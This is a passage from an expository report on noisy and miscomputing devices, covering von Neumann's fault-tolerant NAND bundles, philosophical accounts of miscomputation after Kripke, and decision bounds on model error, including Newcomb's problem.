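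His gates are NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1. To apply NAND to two bundles, N separate gates each take one wire from each bundle. Suppose both bundles stand for 1 but 5% of the wires in each are wrong. Every output wire should be 0, but even with perfect gates about 9.75% are 1, because a single wrong input makes a gate's output wrong. One NAND step has nearly doubled the error rate and put the output bundle in the malfunction range.

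The signal therefore has to be restored, as in electronic circuits where some vacuum tubes perform logic and others amplify the signal. Two more layers of NAND gates do this, with each gate combining two wires from the same bundle. If a fraction α of the wires is on before these layers, a fraction 2α² − α⁴ is on after them. For α = 9.75%, this is 1.9%. The wires have to be shuffled between layers so that two wires with the same error rarely meet at a gate.

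With unreliable gates, each layer also adds its own errors. The table shows the same example through all three layers for very large bundles.

| Failure rate of each gate | Wrong wires in each input bundle | Wrong wires after NAND and restoration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 3.5% |
| 2% | 5% | 8.1% |

When gates fail 0.5% of the time, the bundle comes out with fewer errors than it went in with and can enter the next operation. At 2%, it comes out with more errors. Von Neumann calculated the limit as 1.07%. Above that rate, the risk of a malfunction stays above some fixed level no matter how many wires a bundle has.

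Below the limit, larger bundles can make malfunctions arbitrarily rare. If gates fail 0.5% of the time, his formula gives the probability of a malfunction per operation as about 3% with 1,000 wires per bundle, 6 in a million with 5,000, and 3 in 10 billion with 10,000. (His own table has slightly lower values.) He estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every 5 microseconds, would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for 8 hours between errors. Because restoration also triples the number of gates, he considered the method impractical with the technology of the time.

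The 1.07% figure applies to this construction, not to noisy computers in general. The calculation assumes that all gates fail independently and at the same constant rate, which von Neumann calls unrealistic. He also relied partly on conjecture for the shuffling. According to *Majority Gate Reality* (2008), a blog post about the lectures, Nicholas Pippenger later supplied an explicit construction for it.

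### The count belongs to the map

With bundles, the abstraction map τ counts the wires that are on in each bundle instead of reading one wire. The map is still constructive, because each bit has its own bundle, but it needs a third value for bundles with between 7% and 93% of their wires on.

We can also see this with three copies of the noisy device. If τ takes the majority of their three output wires, the error is 0.12%. If a gate in the machine takes the majority and τ reads that gate's output, the error is 2.11%. The copies are the same in both cases, but the error is higher in the second because the gate can fail, while τ always computes the majority correctly.

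This map corrects scattered errors in an answer that the device has already produced, rather than supplying the answer itself. It only takes a count over one bundle and has no access to the inputs, so it can't compute "A and B and C". If the device's outputs were random, the count would be random too.

Someone or something still has to count the votes. *Majority Gate Reality* asks why readers think they can take a majority vote reliably, when their thoughts also depend on noisy components. If the output controls a motor, the motor's response to the whole bundle matters. An error of 0.12% describes the complete system only if whatever uses the output is almost perfectly reliable.

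### Robustness as part of the definition

A preprint from July 2026 makes tolerance of noise a condition for implementing a computation. Dehghani (2026), in *Autonomous Physical Computation*, calls exact commutation an idealisation and requires each abstract state to correspond to a whole region of physical states. The condition has two parts:

- Any two regions are more than 2ε apart, where ε is the uncertainty in the physical state. Two states can then each be off by ε without becoming indistinguishable.
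- From any state within ε of a region, the device lands in the correct next region with probability at least 1 − δ.

The second part includes restoration, since the device may start slightly outside a region but must end up inside the next one. Using regions also avoids a problem in Dehghani and Caterina's earlier definition. Its strict form requires a one-to-one match between physical and abstract states, which rules out any circuit where 4.2 and 4.9 volts both count as 1, though they did suggest relaxing this requirement.

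Using both ε and δ solves the problem with a single ε, because ε limits the size of disturbances and δ limits the frequency of errors. If we treat a complete run as one step, the noisy device passes for any δ of at least 0.02, provided its voltages are well separated. The always-zero device fails for every δ below 1, because it never reaches the right region on the input 1 1 1. It fails no matter how rare that input is, since the condition covers every starting state. The regrouped device passes if the abstract states include only inputs and outputs, but fails if they also include S.

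Whoever applies the condition chooses δ, so Fletcher's question of what counts as close enough remains open. A guarantee for each step also gives only a weak guarantee for a long computation. With δ = 0.02, the probability that 50 consecutive steps are all correct could be as low as 36%.

Dehghani's main example is a droplet that bounces on a vibrating liquid, steered by the waves it leaves behind. The waves record the droplet's path, but they fade. If they take 100 bounces to decay to about 37% of their height, two wave patterns that initially differ by ten times the smallest distinguishable amount become indistinguishable after about 230 bounces.

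Dehghani concludes that the droplet has memory, but that nobody has shown it has the separated regions and reliable transitions the definition requires. Autonomous computation further requires that the system's own state select the next operation, and the droplet fails this condition because the experimenters trigger the erasure of its memory from outside. The preprint proposes ways to build a system that would pass but reports no experiment with one.

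### What repetition can repair

A single device whose output flips at random can still compute a function at any flip rate below 50%. If the flips are independent, a reliable reader can run the device repeatedly on the same input and take the majority output. At a flip rate of 2%, three runs reduce the error rate to 0.12%. At 45%, reducing it below 1% takes more than 500 runs, which may be useless in practice, but the device's output still depends on the right answer. At exactly 50%, the output is unrelated to the right answer, so repeated runs don't help.

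A machine made of many such devices faces stricter limits, because the parts that restore the signal are noisy too. The noisy device's 2% flip rate is harmless for someone who can repeat a run, but it exceeds the 1.07% that von Neumann's bundles of NAND gates can tolerate. So whether a given amount of noise is too much depends on what the rest of the machine does with the output.

Low noise, however, is not evidence that a device computes the right function. The always-zero device has no noise, but it is wrong in 12.5% of runs when all inputs are equally probable. A device with the intended wiring whose output flips at random one time in eight has the same error rate. Taking the majority of three runs on each input reduces the noisy device's error to 4.3%, but the always-zero device's error stays at 12.5% because it gives the same wrong answer to 1 1 1 every time.

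## When is a wrong output a fault, and when is it a different function?

The always-zero device can be described as computing "A and B and C" badly or the constant 0 perfectly, and repeated runs can't show which description is right. If an engineer ordered a conjunction device, its last gate has failed, but if she ordered a part that holds a line at 0, it works perfectly. Philosophers call it miscomputation when a physical system computes something incorrectly, and they disagree about what would make the first description true and the second false.

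### Malfunctioning as what?

Saul Kripke argued that nothing in a machine's physical make-up decides between such descriptions. He made the argument in a long footnote in his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* and developed it in a 1984 lecture, which *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) sets out from a transcript. Kripke was arguing against functionalism, one version of which compares mental states to the states of a program that many kinds of hardware could run.

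The book's best-known example, as retold in *Kripke contra computationalism* (Feser, 2012), concerns a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke defines a function called "quus" that equals the sum if both numbers are below 57 and equals 5 otherwise. All the person's past answers fit "quus" as well as "plus", so a sceptic can ask what makes 125, rather than 5, the right answer to 68 + 57. The same question arises for an adding machine. If it prints 5 for 68 + 57, it may be adding incorrectly or computing "quus" correctly.

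Several commenters on Feser's post object that anyone who looks inside the device and understands its circuit can work out what it will do on inputs it has never received. The worry about untested cases doesn't apply to the three-input devices, since we can test all eight input combinations.

But Kripke also relies on the fact that every real machine sometimes goes wrong and eventually breaks down. What a machine will do can therefore differ from what it should do, and a complete table of its outputs lists only what it will do. We know that the always-zero device outputs 0 on 1 1 1, but we can't tell from the table whether it should.

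The claim that the device would have output 1 if it hadn't malfunctioned already assumes a choice of program. Kripke argues that "malfunctioning" on its own doesn't express a physical property, which Burgess calls the most crucial point of the discussion. An object malfunctions only when we consider it as an implementation of a particular program. The always-zero device malfunctions on 1 1 1 if we consider it as a conjunction device. Considered as a constant device, it would malfunction if the gate came loose and it output 1. Both of these may be physical facts, but neither determines which program to choose.

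Burgess adds that one has to say how the object's physical states correspond to the program's states. In this report's terms, whether an output is a malfunction depends on the choice of high-level model and abstraction map.

We seldom notice this because people build most machines with definite intentions. Kripke asks us to imagine one that "just fell from the sky".

### A norm from the purpose of the mechanism

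Gualtiero Piccinini argues that a computer's purpose sets the standard for a correct output. On his mechanistic account, a computer is a mechanism whose parts have the function of performing a computation, where "function" covers both what the parts do and what they are for. The always-zero device is therefore a broken conjunction device if its purpose is to compute conjunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with causal accounts, on which a computer that gives a wrong answer for a function f has computed some other function g. On Piccinini's account, the computer failed to compute f, or at least failed to complete the computation correctly.

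We can measure a device against more than one purpose. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, lists five standards that Piccinini distinguishes. For each standard, the table gives a history that would lead to a device that outputs 0 on every input.

| How the output came to be always 0 | Standard that it violates |
|---|---|
| The designer wanted "A and B and C" but drew the last gate with its inputs disconnected | The designer's intentions |
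| The drawing was right, but the factory left out a connection | The blueprint |
| The factory built the device correctly, and the gate stuck later | What the factory actually built |
| The last gate is programmable, and someone loaded the wrong setting | The intended program |
| The device works, but the user connects one input to the wrong terminal | Correct usage |

Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, also sort errors by where they arise. They separate errors of functioning, in which a physical part fails, from errors of design, and they argue that "malfunction" in its usual philosophical sense covers only one type of miscomputation. Dewhurst counts only the third row of the table as an error of functioning. He traces the distinction to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1950 that abstract machines are by definition incapable of errors of functioning.

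*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) applies the idea to a program that calculates factorials. The program starts as a specification, which becomes a mathematical function, then an algorithm, then code that runs on hardware. The algorithm might add where it should multiply, giving 7 instead of 6 for the factorial of 3. If the code expresses this algorithm faithfully and the hardware runs the code without a fault, 7 is the correct output according to the algorithm but wrong according to the specification.

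A repairer can use this classification to decide whom to call, but only after someone has set the specification. If the engineer had asked for a constant output of 0, the same hardware would contain no error at any level.

### What does a broken device compute?

In *How to Explain Miscomputation*, Tucker (2018) thinks that Piccinini, and Fresco and Primiero, leave out half of the explanation. They count any failure of a computing system to do its job as a miscomputation, but a calculator with a dead battery also fails, and it isn't computing at all. Because a device that miscomputes is still computing, a theory of miscomputation has to specify what the device computes while it malfunctions.

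Tucker proposes that what a device computes depends only on its internal organisation, meaning how its parts respond to inputs, while what it should compute depends partly on something outside it, such as a designer's intentions, its evolutionary history or a larger system that contains it. The device miscomputes when the two differ. He imagines three devices that should all output 0 when both inputs are 0, where any positive voltage up to 5 volts represents 0. The first does so, the second outputs 9 volts, and the third outputs nothing. The second computes a different function from the first, and the third doesn't compute.

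The proposal also affects which abstraction map suits a faulty device. Suppose the design counts anything up to 3 volts as 0 and anything above 5 volts as 1, and two 1s should give 0. A damaged device responds one way to anything up to 6 volts and another way to anything above 8. With 6 volts on both inputs, it outputs 3 volts. Under the designer's map, it has correctly turned two 1s into a 0. Tucker says that it has turned two 0s into a 0, because it doesn't treat 6 volts differently from 3. An error measure that uses the designer's map assigns this run no error. Lowering one input from 6 volts to 3 would expose the damage if the design requires a different output for those inputs.

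Tucker holds that a system isn't computing if varying its inputs makes no difference to its output, and his example is a device with its output stuck at 2 volts. On this account, the always-zero device as a whole computes nothing, so it is neither a conjunction device that computes wrongly nor a working constant device. Its first gate still responds to a and b, so that part presumably still computes "A and B".

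This rule seems right for a device that has broken, but it also excludes a part built to output 0. Mathematicians count constant functions as computable, and it would be odd if no physical device could compute one. The rule also doesn't help with other stuck wires. If input wire a is stuck high in a device with the intended wiring, the output is "B and C". This device responds to its inputs, so Tucker can say it computes "B and C", but that is a fault only because the designer wanted the output to depend on all three inputs.

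The noisy device falls outside Tucker's main account because he assumes, for simplicity, that computation is deterministic. At a flip rate of 0.5, it would also fail his condition that inputs and outputs must not match up at random.

Dewhurst goes further and denies that miscomputation exists. He considers an AND gate whose sensitivity to voltage has drifted so that it now computes OR. The gate is a malfunctioning component, he says, but it computes OR correctly, because the only rule it follows is the one in its physical structure. In his view, design errors are mistakes by people, and physical faults either stop the computation or change which function the device computes.

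Much of this disagreement is about words. Tucker and Dewhurst could both say that the gate now computes OR and that its designer wanted AND. Dewhurst suspects that Tucker might accept restricting "computation" to what the device actually does. However the word is used, calling the change a fault requires a norm from outside the gate.

### The function with the lowest error

An error measure seems to offer a way around this. We could say that a device computes whichever function it matches best, and that any remaining mismatch is a fault. The table shows the share of wrong outputs for three candidate functions when all inputs are equally likely and nobody intervenes.

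| Candidate function | Noisy device | Always-zero device | Regrouped device |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B and C" | 2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| "B and C" | 14% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Constant 0 | 14% | 0% | 12.5% |

The rule gives the expected answer for the noisy and regrouped devices, but it classifies the always-zero device as a sound constant device. There are 2⁸ = 256 functions from three bits to one, and a device that always gives the same output for the same input matches one of them exactly. If all 256 are candidates, the rule can never classify such a device as faulty.

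The noise in the noisy device also doesn't count as a fault if we allow kernels as candidates, since "A and B and C, flipped with probability 0.02" describes the device perfectly. The same rule implies that no calculator multiplies. Kripke points out that machines with bounded memory can't multiply numbers of every size, so multiplication with an upper limit always describes a calculator better than multiplication does.

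The usual remedy is to prefer simpler functions. Suppose an adder for whole numbers from 0 to 99 prints 5 for 68 + 57 and is right for every other ordered pair. "Addition, except for this pair" matches the adder perfectly, while plain addition is wrong for one pair in 10,000. If we penalize candidate functions for the length of their rules, plain addition scores better and the 5 counts as a fault, which most people would say it is.

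For the always-zero device, this makes matters worse, because constant 0 is simpler than "A and B and C" as well as more accurate. Stuck wires have this effect throughout the intended circuit. Any of the five wires can be stuck low or high, which makes ten possible faults:

- With any wire stuck low, the output is always 0.
- With a, b or c stuck high, the device computes the conjunction of the other two inputs.
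- With m stuck high, the output equals C.
- With y stuck high, the output is always 1.

In all ten cases, the broken device exactly matches a function that needs fewer gates than "A and B and C". Preferring simpler functions helps us avoid strange rules with exceptions, but these faults remove a dependence instead of adding an exception.

Someone must also choose the size of the penalty for complexity. Suppose the penalty is λ for each AND gate, so that "A and B and C" has a penalty of 2λ and constant 0 has none. If λ is above 0.0625, the regrouped device counts as a faulty constant device, even though it never gives a wrong output. If each input is 1 with probability 0.1, constant 0 differs from the device's output in only 1 of 1,000 runs on average, and the limit for λ falls to 0.0005. By this rule, moving a working device to a place where its inputs are rarely 1 could turn it into a broken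 one, which is hard to believe.

Kripke briefly considered the reply that people mean the simplest function that fits their answers. According to Burgess, he objected that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that any human measure would itself need interpreting, so the sceptic could raise the same doubt about it.

Followers of the philosopher David Lewis appeal instead to functions that are natural in themselves, regardless of what people find simple. Burgess compares this to a crystal that splits along its own planes even if the cutter's taps are imprecise. He finds the idea hard to believe, but it would at least give a reason to prefer "plus" to "quus". It would help much less with the stuck gate, because conjunction is not obviously more natural than constant 0.

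### A device that nobody designed

Judged by its design, the engineer's device is broken, as we would ordinarily say, because she wanted it to compute a conjunction. But if a physically identical object fell from the sky, it would have no purpose on Piccinini's account, so it wouldn't compute anything and couldn't miscompute.

Someone who finds the object could give it a purpose by using it, but Tucker notes that Piccinini requires the object, or at least properly working members of its kind, to be capable of the computation. This object belongs to no kind with working members, so a finder who wants a conjunction device can't make it a broken one just by intending it for that use. At most, she can use it to hold a line at 0, which it does without error.

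The fallen object and the engineer's device have the same errors relative to every model, under every intervention. If only one is broken, no measure of those errors can explain the difference.

Tucker doesn't think a system needs a purpose to compute, and he accepts that on his account even solar systems may compute. For readers who find this too broad, he sketches a variant in which purpose determines whether a system computes, while its internal structure still determines which function it computes. On either version, the fallen object can't miscompute without a norm.

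Living things are a harder case because they have a history but no designer. Suppose a cell should start a defensive response when three chemical signals arrive together, but in some animals the response never comes. One could say that "should" refers to what helped the animals' ancestors survive. Feser reports that Jeff Buechner, who published an account of Kripke's lecture, objects that for any program natural selection might have favoured, there is another with equal survival value.

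The strength of this objection depends on the case. If the three signals never arrived together in the species' past, a working response and a missing one had the same effect on survival, apart from any burden of maintaining the response, so selection for responding to the three signals can't make "A and B and C" the norm. But if the signals often arrived together and animals without the response died, selection distinguished a working response from a missing one. Selection still can't separate functions that differ only in circumstances that never arose, but far fewer serious candidates remain for the cell's function.

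Burgess takes the stricter view that a Darwinian, who has no designer to appeal to, can say that the heart moves blood around the body but not that this is what the heart is for. If he is right, selection explains why the response is common but doesn't make its absence a fault.

Even if history does supply norms, they may be out of date. Dewhurst borrows an example from the philosopher of biology Justin Garson, in which a child becomes aggressive to cope with an abusive home and is later diagnosed with conduct disorder. The behaviour helped in the first environment but does harm in the new one, and Garson calls this a mismatch rather than a malfunction. Anyone who uses purpose to identify faults therefore also has to specify which environment counts.

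### Finding the faulty part

Once the engineer has said that she wants "A and B and C" by way of S, interventions can locate the fault. For the always-zero device, she could proceed as follows:

1. Set a and b to each of their four combinations. The inner wire is right every time, so the first gate works.
2. Set m and c to each of their four combinations. The output should be 1 when both are high, but it stays at 0.
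3. Set y high directly. The instrument reads 1, so the output wire and the instrument work.

The fault is therefore in the last gate. The same tests on the regrouped device show mismatches at both gates, but these disappear if the engineer accepts "B and C" as the inner variable.

The always-zero device also passes every test if she replaces the model's last equation with Y = 0. She can use the measured errors to rank the models she proposes and to see which part departs from each, but not to decide which model the device ought to match.

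The tests show that the first gate works but nothing uses its result, which suggests that somebody meant the output to depend on it. One commenter under Feser's post is confident that we could tell an adding machine from a "quadding" machine even if we found it on an alien planet. That may well be true, but we would have to assume something about what builders usually want. Another commenter points out that a fuse is meant to blow. The stuck gate could likewise be a lock that the maker installed to disable the output.

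Such assumptions can sometimes be quantified. Suppose an unlabelled crate holds 95 conjunction devices and five devices designed to always output 0, and that each conjunction device has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having its output stuck at 0. If a device drawn at random outputs 0 on all eight inputs, the probability that it is working as designed is about 98%. If the factory makes only conjunction devices, a device with the same outputs is certainly broken.

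## How much error can a decision tolerate?

Someone who has to use a device cares whether she will make good decisions if she treats its output as the value of "A and B and C", and she may not care whether its faults count as malfunctions.

Suppose she earns $100 whenever the output is 1. She can leave the inputs at 0 0 0 for free, or pay to set them to 1 1 1. If setting them costs $10, the paid option is worth $90 according to the model and the free option is worth $0. The noisy device has an error rate of 2%, so the true averages are $88 and $2, and the paid option is still better. If setting the inputs costs $97, the paid option is worth $3 according to the model. With the same error rate, its true average is $1, against $2 for the free option, so she would choose wrongly if she relied on the model.

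### How large a lead is safe

The total variation distance between two distributions p and q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event:

TV(p, q) = max over events E of |p(E) − q(E)| = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

It is also the smallest share of probability we would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the outputs of the noisy device and the noiseless model, it is 0.02 on every input.

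Suppose that, for each option, the true distribution of outcomes lies within total variation δ of the modelled one. Suppose also that the best and worst payoffs within any one option differ by at most R. To get from the modelled distribution to the true one, we move at most a share δ of the probability, and each move changes the payoff by at most R. The expected payoff of each option is therefore off by at most δR. At worst, the model overrates its best option by δR and underrates a rival by δR. The best option in the model is therefore also the best in reality whenever

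lead over every other option > 2δR

In the example, R is $100 and 2δR is $4, so she can safely rely on the model as long as setting the inputs costs less than $96. The cost doesn't count towards R because she pays it whatever the output is. If the lead is smaller than 2δR, the choice may still be right. If it is wrong, she loses at most the difference between 2δR and the lead, which is $1 when the cost is $97.

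The value of δ has to hold for every option she is considering, including ones that hardly anyone takes. For the always-zero device with all three inputs set high, δ is 1. At a price of $10, she expects to gain $90 but loses $10.

The bound also applies to someone who reads the output before choosing, but her options are then rules for responding to it. Suppose the input 1 1 1 means danger and has probability 0.001. Evacuating costs $10, and staying when there is danger costs $100. With a perfect device, evacuating at every alarm costs 1 cent per run on average, and never evacuating costs 10 cents. With the noisy device, about 95% of the alarms are false, and evacuating at every alarm costs about 21 cents, so she would do better to ignore the alarms, which still costs 10 cents. The bound did not guarantee that evacuating at every alarm would remain the better rule, because its 9-cent advantage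 with the perfect device was smaller than 2δR, which is $4.

### Starting from a Jensen–Shannon distance

Often the only available figure is a Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how well one sample tells two distributions apart. Pinsker's inequality converts it into a limit on δ. With natural logarithms, it states that

KL(p‖m) ≥ 2 · TV(p, m)²

Here m is the average of p and q. It lies halfway between them, so its total variation distance from each is δ/2. Both KL divergences are then at least 2(δ/2)² = δ²/2, and so is their average, the square of the Jensen–Shannon distance d. Rischel and Weichwald score their recognition game in base-2 logarithms. In that base we divide by ln 2, which gives

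δ ≤ √(2 ln 2) · d ≈ 1.18 d

A lead of more than about 2.36 dR is therefore safe. The error for a whole model is the largest distance over all interventions on its variables, so it covers every option that amounts to such an intervention. This requires that the payoffs depend only on those variables and that the person carries out the interventions as the intervention kernel describes. The errors of two simplifications at worst add up, so errors of 0.05 and 0.10 total at most 0.15, which keeps δ below 0.18.

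This conversion gives a very loose bound on δ when errors are rare. The noisy device has a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.100 from the noiseless model, so δ is guaranteed to be at most 0.118, almost six times its true value. With that bound, the safe lead in the first example rises from $4 to about $24. But we can't replace 1.18 with a smaller factor. If a device outputs 1 with probability 0.55 and the model gives 0.45, the Jensen–Shannon distance is about 0.085 and δ is 0.10, which is about 1.18 times as large.

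### Two calculators that may fail

A choice can also depend on whether two devices compute the same function. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines a calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor but haven't worked out the product. A reliable source tells you that it is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you consider both equally likely.

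In an ordinary causal model, full knowledge of both starting states would make the two screens independent, because no signal can pass between them in time. The probability that both show 669,186 would then be 25%, but anyone who trusts the calculators would say 50%. Yudkowsky therefore adds an unobserved variable for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each screen. He intends it to represent our ignorance of a mathematical fact, not a physical influence on the calculators.

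He treats faults, such as a stray radiation strike, as separate noise in each calculator, so once we know the true product, a fault in one is no evidence of a fault in the other. Suppose each calculator has a 2% chance of showing the wrong one of the two numbers. If the Mongolian screen shows 669,186, there is a 96% chance that the other screen shows the same number.

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, an online discussion, has a similar example in which two calculators with slightly random transistors show 56,088 and a third shows 56,086. If these are the only possible answers, both equally likely beforehand, and each calculator errs 2% of the time, then 56,088 is correct with probability 98%. A single reading of 56,088 would give the same probability, because the 56,086 reading cancels out one of the two 56,088 readings.

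Yudkowsky describes two bets on the screens in Mongolia and on Neptune. The last column gives the fault rate above which the sensible choice changes.

| You win if | Price | Prize | Choice if neither calculator can fail | Fault rate that reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mongolia shows 669,186 and Neptune shows 669,168 | $0.10 | $100 | Refuse | about 0.1% |
| Mongolia shows 669,186 or Neptune shows 669,168 | $2.00 | $2.10 | Accept | about 5% |

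The first bet always loses if the calculators are faultless. At a fault rate of 2%, it wins 1.96% of the time, so a ticket that costs 10 cents is worth $1.96 on average. The second bet always wins if the calculators are faultless. At the same fault rate it loses 1.96% of the time, but the ticket is still worth buying. Without faults, the better choice in each bet is worth 10 cents more than the alternative, but the prize is almost 50 times larger in the first bet.

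Yudkowsky says that a tiny change in a probability should rarely change what we do, unless the options are nearly tied. By the bound above, options are nearly tied when the lead is small compared with δR, so a $100 prize can make a fault rate of 0.2% matter.

### A copy of the person who chooses

In Newcomb's problem, the person choosing takes the place of one of the calculators. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is closed and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor has already guessed her choice, and put the million in box B only if it guessed that she would take only box B. In the past, 99% of its guesses were right.

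*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that an agent treat her decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes her beliefs and goals and returns an action. A predictor with a model of her runs an imperfect copy of the same function. The function's output therefore determines both what she does and, barring errors, what the predictor guesses, just as one product determines what two calculators show when they multiply the same numbers.

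Functional decision theory evaluates her options by setting the output of this function. If the output is "one box", box B is full with probability 0.99, and she gets $990,000 on average. If the output is "two boxes", that probability is 0.01, and she gets $11,000 on average, so the theory recommends taking one box.

With a perfect copy, taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking two yields $1,000, a lead of $999,000. An error by the copy changes the payoff of either option by $1,000,000. If the copy errs with probability at most δ whichever output the function gives, errors reduce the expected lead by at most $2,000,000 δ. Taking one box therefore remains better as long as 2,000,000 δ is below 999,000, which means the copy must be right with probability above 0.5005.

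A direct calculation gives the same threshold. If the copy is right with probability p in both cases, taking one box is worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p). The first is larger when p exceeds 0.5005. The copy needs to be only slightly better than a coin toss because box A holds only $1,000. If it held $900,000, the copy would have to be right more than 95% of the time.

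In the earlier paper, Yudkowsky represents an imperfect prediction by an arrow from the agent's computation to the predictor's guess, with a probability attached. He calls this "somewhat ad-hoc", because causal diagrams are not well suited to uncertainty about related mathematical claims. He also considers a predictor that probably runs a computation matching the agent's, and adds a variable that selects which computation the predictor runs.

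Suppose the predictor runs a faithful copy with probability g, and otherwise makes a guess that doesn't depend on her function. Setting the output to "one box" rather than "two boxes" then raises the chance of a full box by g. This is worth more than the $1,000 in box A if g is above 0.001. This matches the threshold of 0.5005, since a predictor that runs a faithful copy once in a thousand times and otherwise tosses a coin is right 50.05% of the time.

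### A good record is not enough

If 99% of past players took one box, a predictor who always guesses "one box" would have been right 99% of the time. But when the function's output is set to "two boxes", this predictor is always wrong. Box B is full either way, so functional decision theory recommends taking both boxes against this predictor. The predictor's success depends on which players it faced, just as the always-zero device looks reliable when inputs of 1 1 1 are rare.

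You could detect this predictor by keeping separate records for players who take one box and players who take both. In Yudkowsky's version of the problem, you have watched a thousand games with both kinds of player, and the predictor was right every time. But even a record like this can arise without a copy.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an imaginary lesion that makes people want to smoke and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Only 1% of other people get the cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. With suitable labels, the probabilities are the same as in Newcomb's problem. Evidential decision theory, which asks which action would be the best news, advises against smoking in its standard form. But a different decision wouldn't change whether someone has the lesion, so functional decision theory recommends smoking to anyone who enjoys it. (Yudkowsky and Soares consider the example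 badly confused. If everyone reasoned their way to the same choice, smoking would no longer be a sign of the lesion.)

A predictor could also test players for an inherited trait that has correlated with players' choices in the past. The table compares this predictor with the other two. In the table, t is the probability that the trait leads the predictor to guess "one box".

| Predictor | Past record | Right if we set the output to "one box" | Right if we set it to "two boxes" | Average for one box | Average for two boxes |
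|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a copy that is right 99% of the time | 99% | 99% | 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Always guesses "one box" | 99% | 100% | 0% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Tests for a trait | 99% | t | 1 − t | $1,000,000t | $1,000,000t + $1,000 |

More generally, taking one box is better when the predictor's two probabilities of being right add up to more than 1.001. The sum is 1.98 for the copy and exactly 1 for the other two. A past record can't replace these figures, because it doesn't show what the predictor would have guessed if the same agent's function had returned a different output.

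It is hard to see how anyone could measure this directly. An engineer can set a wire high, but a function that returns "one box" for given inputs does so by logical necessity, so no one can make it return anything else. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason about such impossible cases, and call this the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. They also have no method for inferring from observation and experiment which things depend on a function's output.

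If the agents are computer programs, we could run a related experiment by changing a single step in a program so that its choice changes, leaving the rest alone, and checking whether the predictor's guess changes too. The constant guesser would fail this test, and so would the trait tester if the change didn't affect the trait. Here we would be intervening on which function the agent runs rather than on the output of a fixed function. The result is evidence about the original agent only if the predictor treats both programs the same way.

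### Rejecting the intervention

Causal decision theorists hold that no level of predictor accuracy justifies taking one box. In their view, choosing means setting the physical act, which cannot change what is already in box B. If box B is full with probability p, the expected value of taking one box is $1,000,000p, and that of taking both is $1,000,000p + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 for every p, even if the predictor has never been wrong.

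Yudkowsky imagines how causal decision theorists would defend this. Suppose an outside force, unknown to the predictor, presses the "one box" button for an agent who would have taken both. She then finds box B empty, as causal decision theory predicts. This test changes the agent's act but not her decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that holding the prediction fixed while the choice changes is like imagining that a working calculator shows the wrong sum while arithmetic stays the same.

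The critical essay *On Functional Decision Theory* defends two-boxing even when both boxes are transparent, because taking both guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. The essay grants that almost all one-boxers leave with $1 million, while most two-boxers leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares think such results count against a theory of rational choice.

*What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) argues that the two recommendations presuppose different probabilistic networks linking the choice to the prediction. If so, a more accurate predictor can't settle the dispute. The bound compares the true and modelled outcomes of each option, and the two sides disagree about what changes when the agent takes an option. The problem doesn't arise for the engineer's device, because both theories agree that setting the input wires can affect the output and that nothing else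 copies her decision.

### Judging a model by the choices it supports

The bound holds for all payoffs with range R, so it is too cautious for many people who know their own payoffs. Like the Jensen–Shannon distance, total variation ignores how far off a predicted temperature is, so δ can be 1 for a one-degree error. If each degree changes her payoff by at most K and the predictions are off by at most w degrees, a lead of more than 2Kw is enough. A metric on states is therefore much more useful to her than total variation.

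Kinney and Watson use payoffs to choose the variables themselves. They allow someone to merge values of a variable only if this doesn't lower the highest expected utility she can reach by intervening. Their example is a person deciding whether to smoke, and which brand. The table gives the probability of dying at each age and the expected utility of each choice.

| Choice | Before 50 | 50 to 69 | 70 to 89 | 90 or later | Expected utility |
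|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 | 1,772 |
| Another brand | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 | 1,729 |
| Not smoking | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 | 1,947 |

The procedure behind the El Niño model, applied strictly, keeps the two brands separate because their probabilities differ slightly. It merges dying before 50 with dying at 90 or later because the two are equally probable whatever the person smokes. Kinney and Watson instead merge the brands, since neither is the best choice, and keep the two age ranges separate, since their utilities differ by about 3,000.

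A small tolerance on probabilities would also merge the brands, whose distributions differ by only 0.004 in total variation. But no such tolerance can distinguish the two ages, because their probabilities are exactly equal. The ages are therefore the stronger argument for taking utilities into account.

Kinney and Watson also reanalysed the El Niño data for an imaginary agent who strongly prefers sea temperatures near 26 °C. The original method found four distinct wind patterns, but theirs found only one that stood out, an extreme form of the westerly winds that accompany El Niño. They consider the objection that such a method merely reflects the agent's preferences and discovers nothing about the climate. They answer that scientific discovery, including the choice of large-scale variables, always serves some goal.

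Variables made for one decision can fail when used for another. Kinney and Watson's rule merges all the options that aren't best, however much they differ. If the person finds that she can't give up smoking, the merged variable doesn't show that Marlboro is better for her by about 43.

Rischel and Weichwald call for a general measure of resemblance for cases where the later use is unknown. The decision bound implies that such a measure can support later decisions. If a model's Jensen–Shannon error is 0.1, anyone who later uses the model can rely on a lead of more than 0.24R, even if the modeller knew nothing about the user's payoffs.

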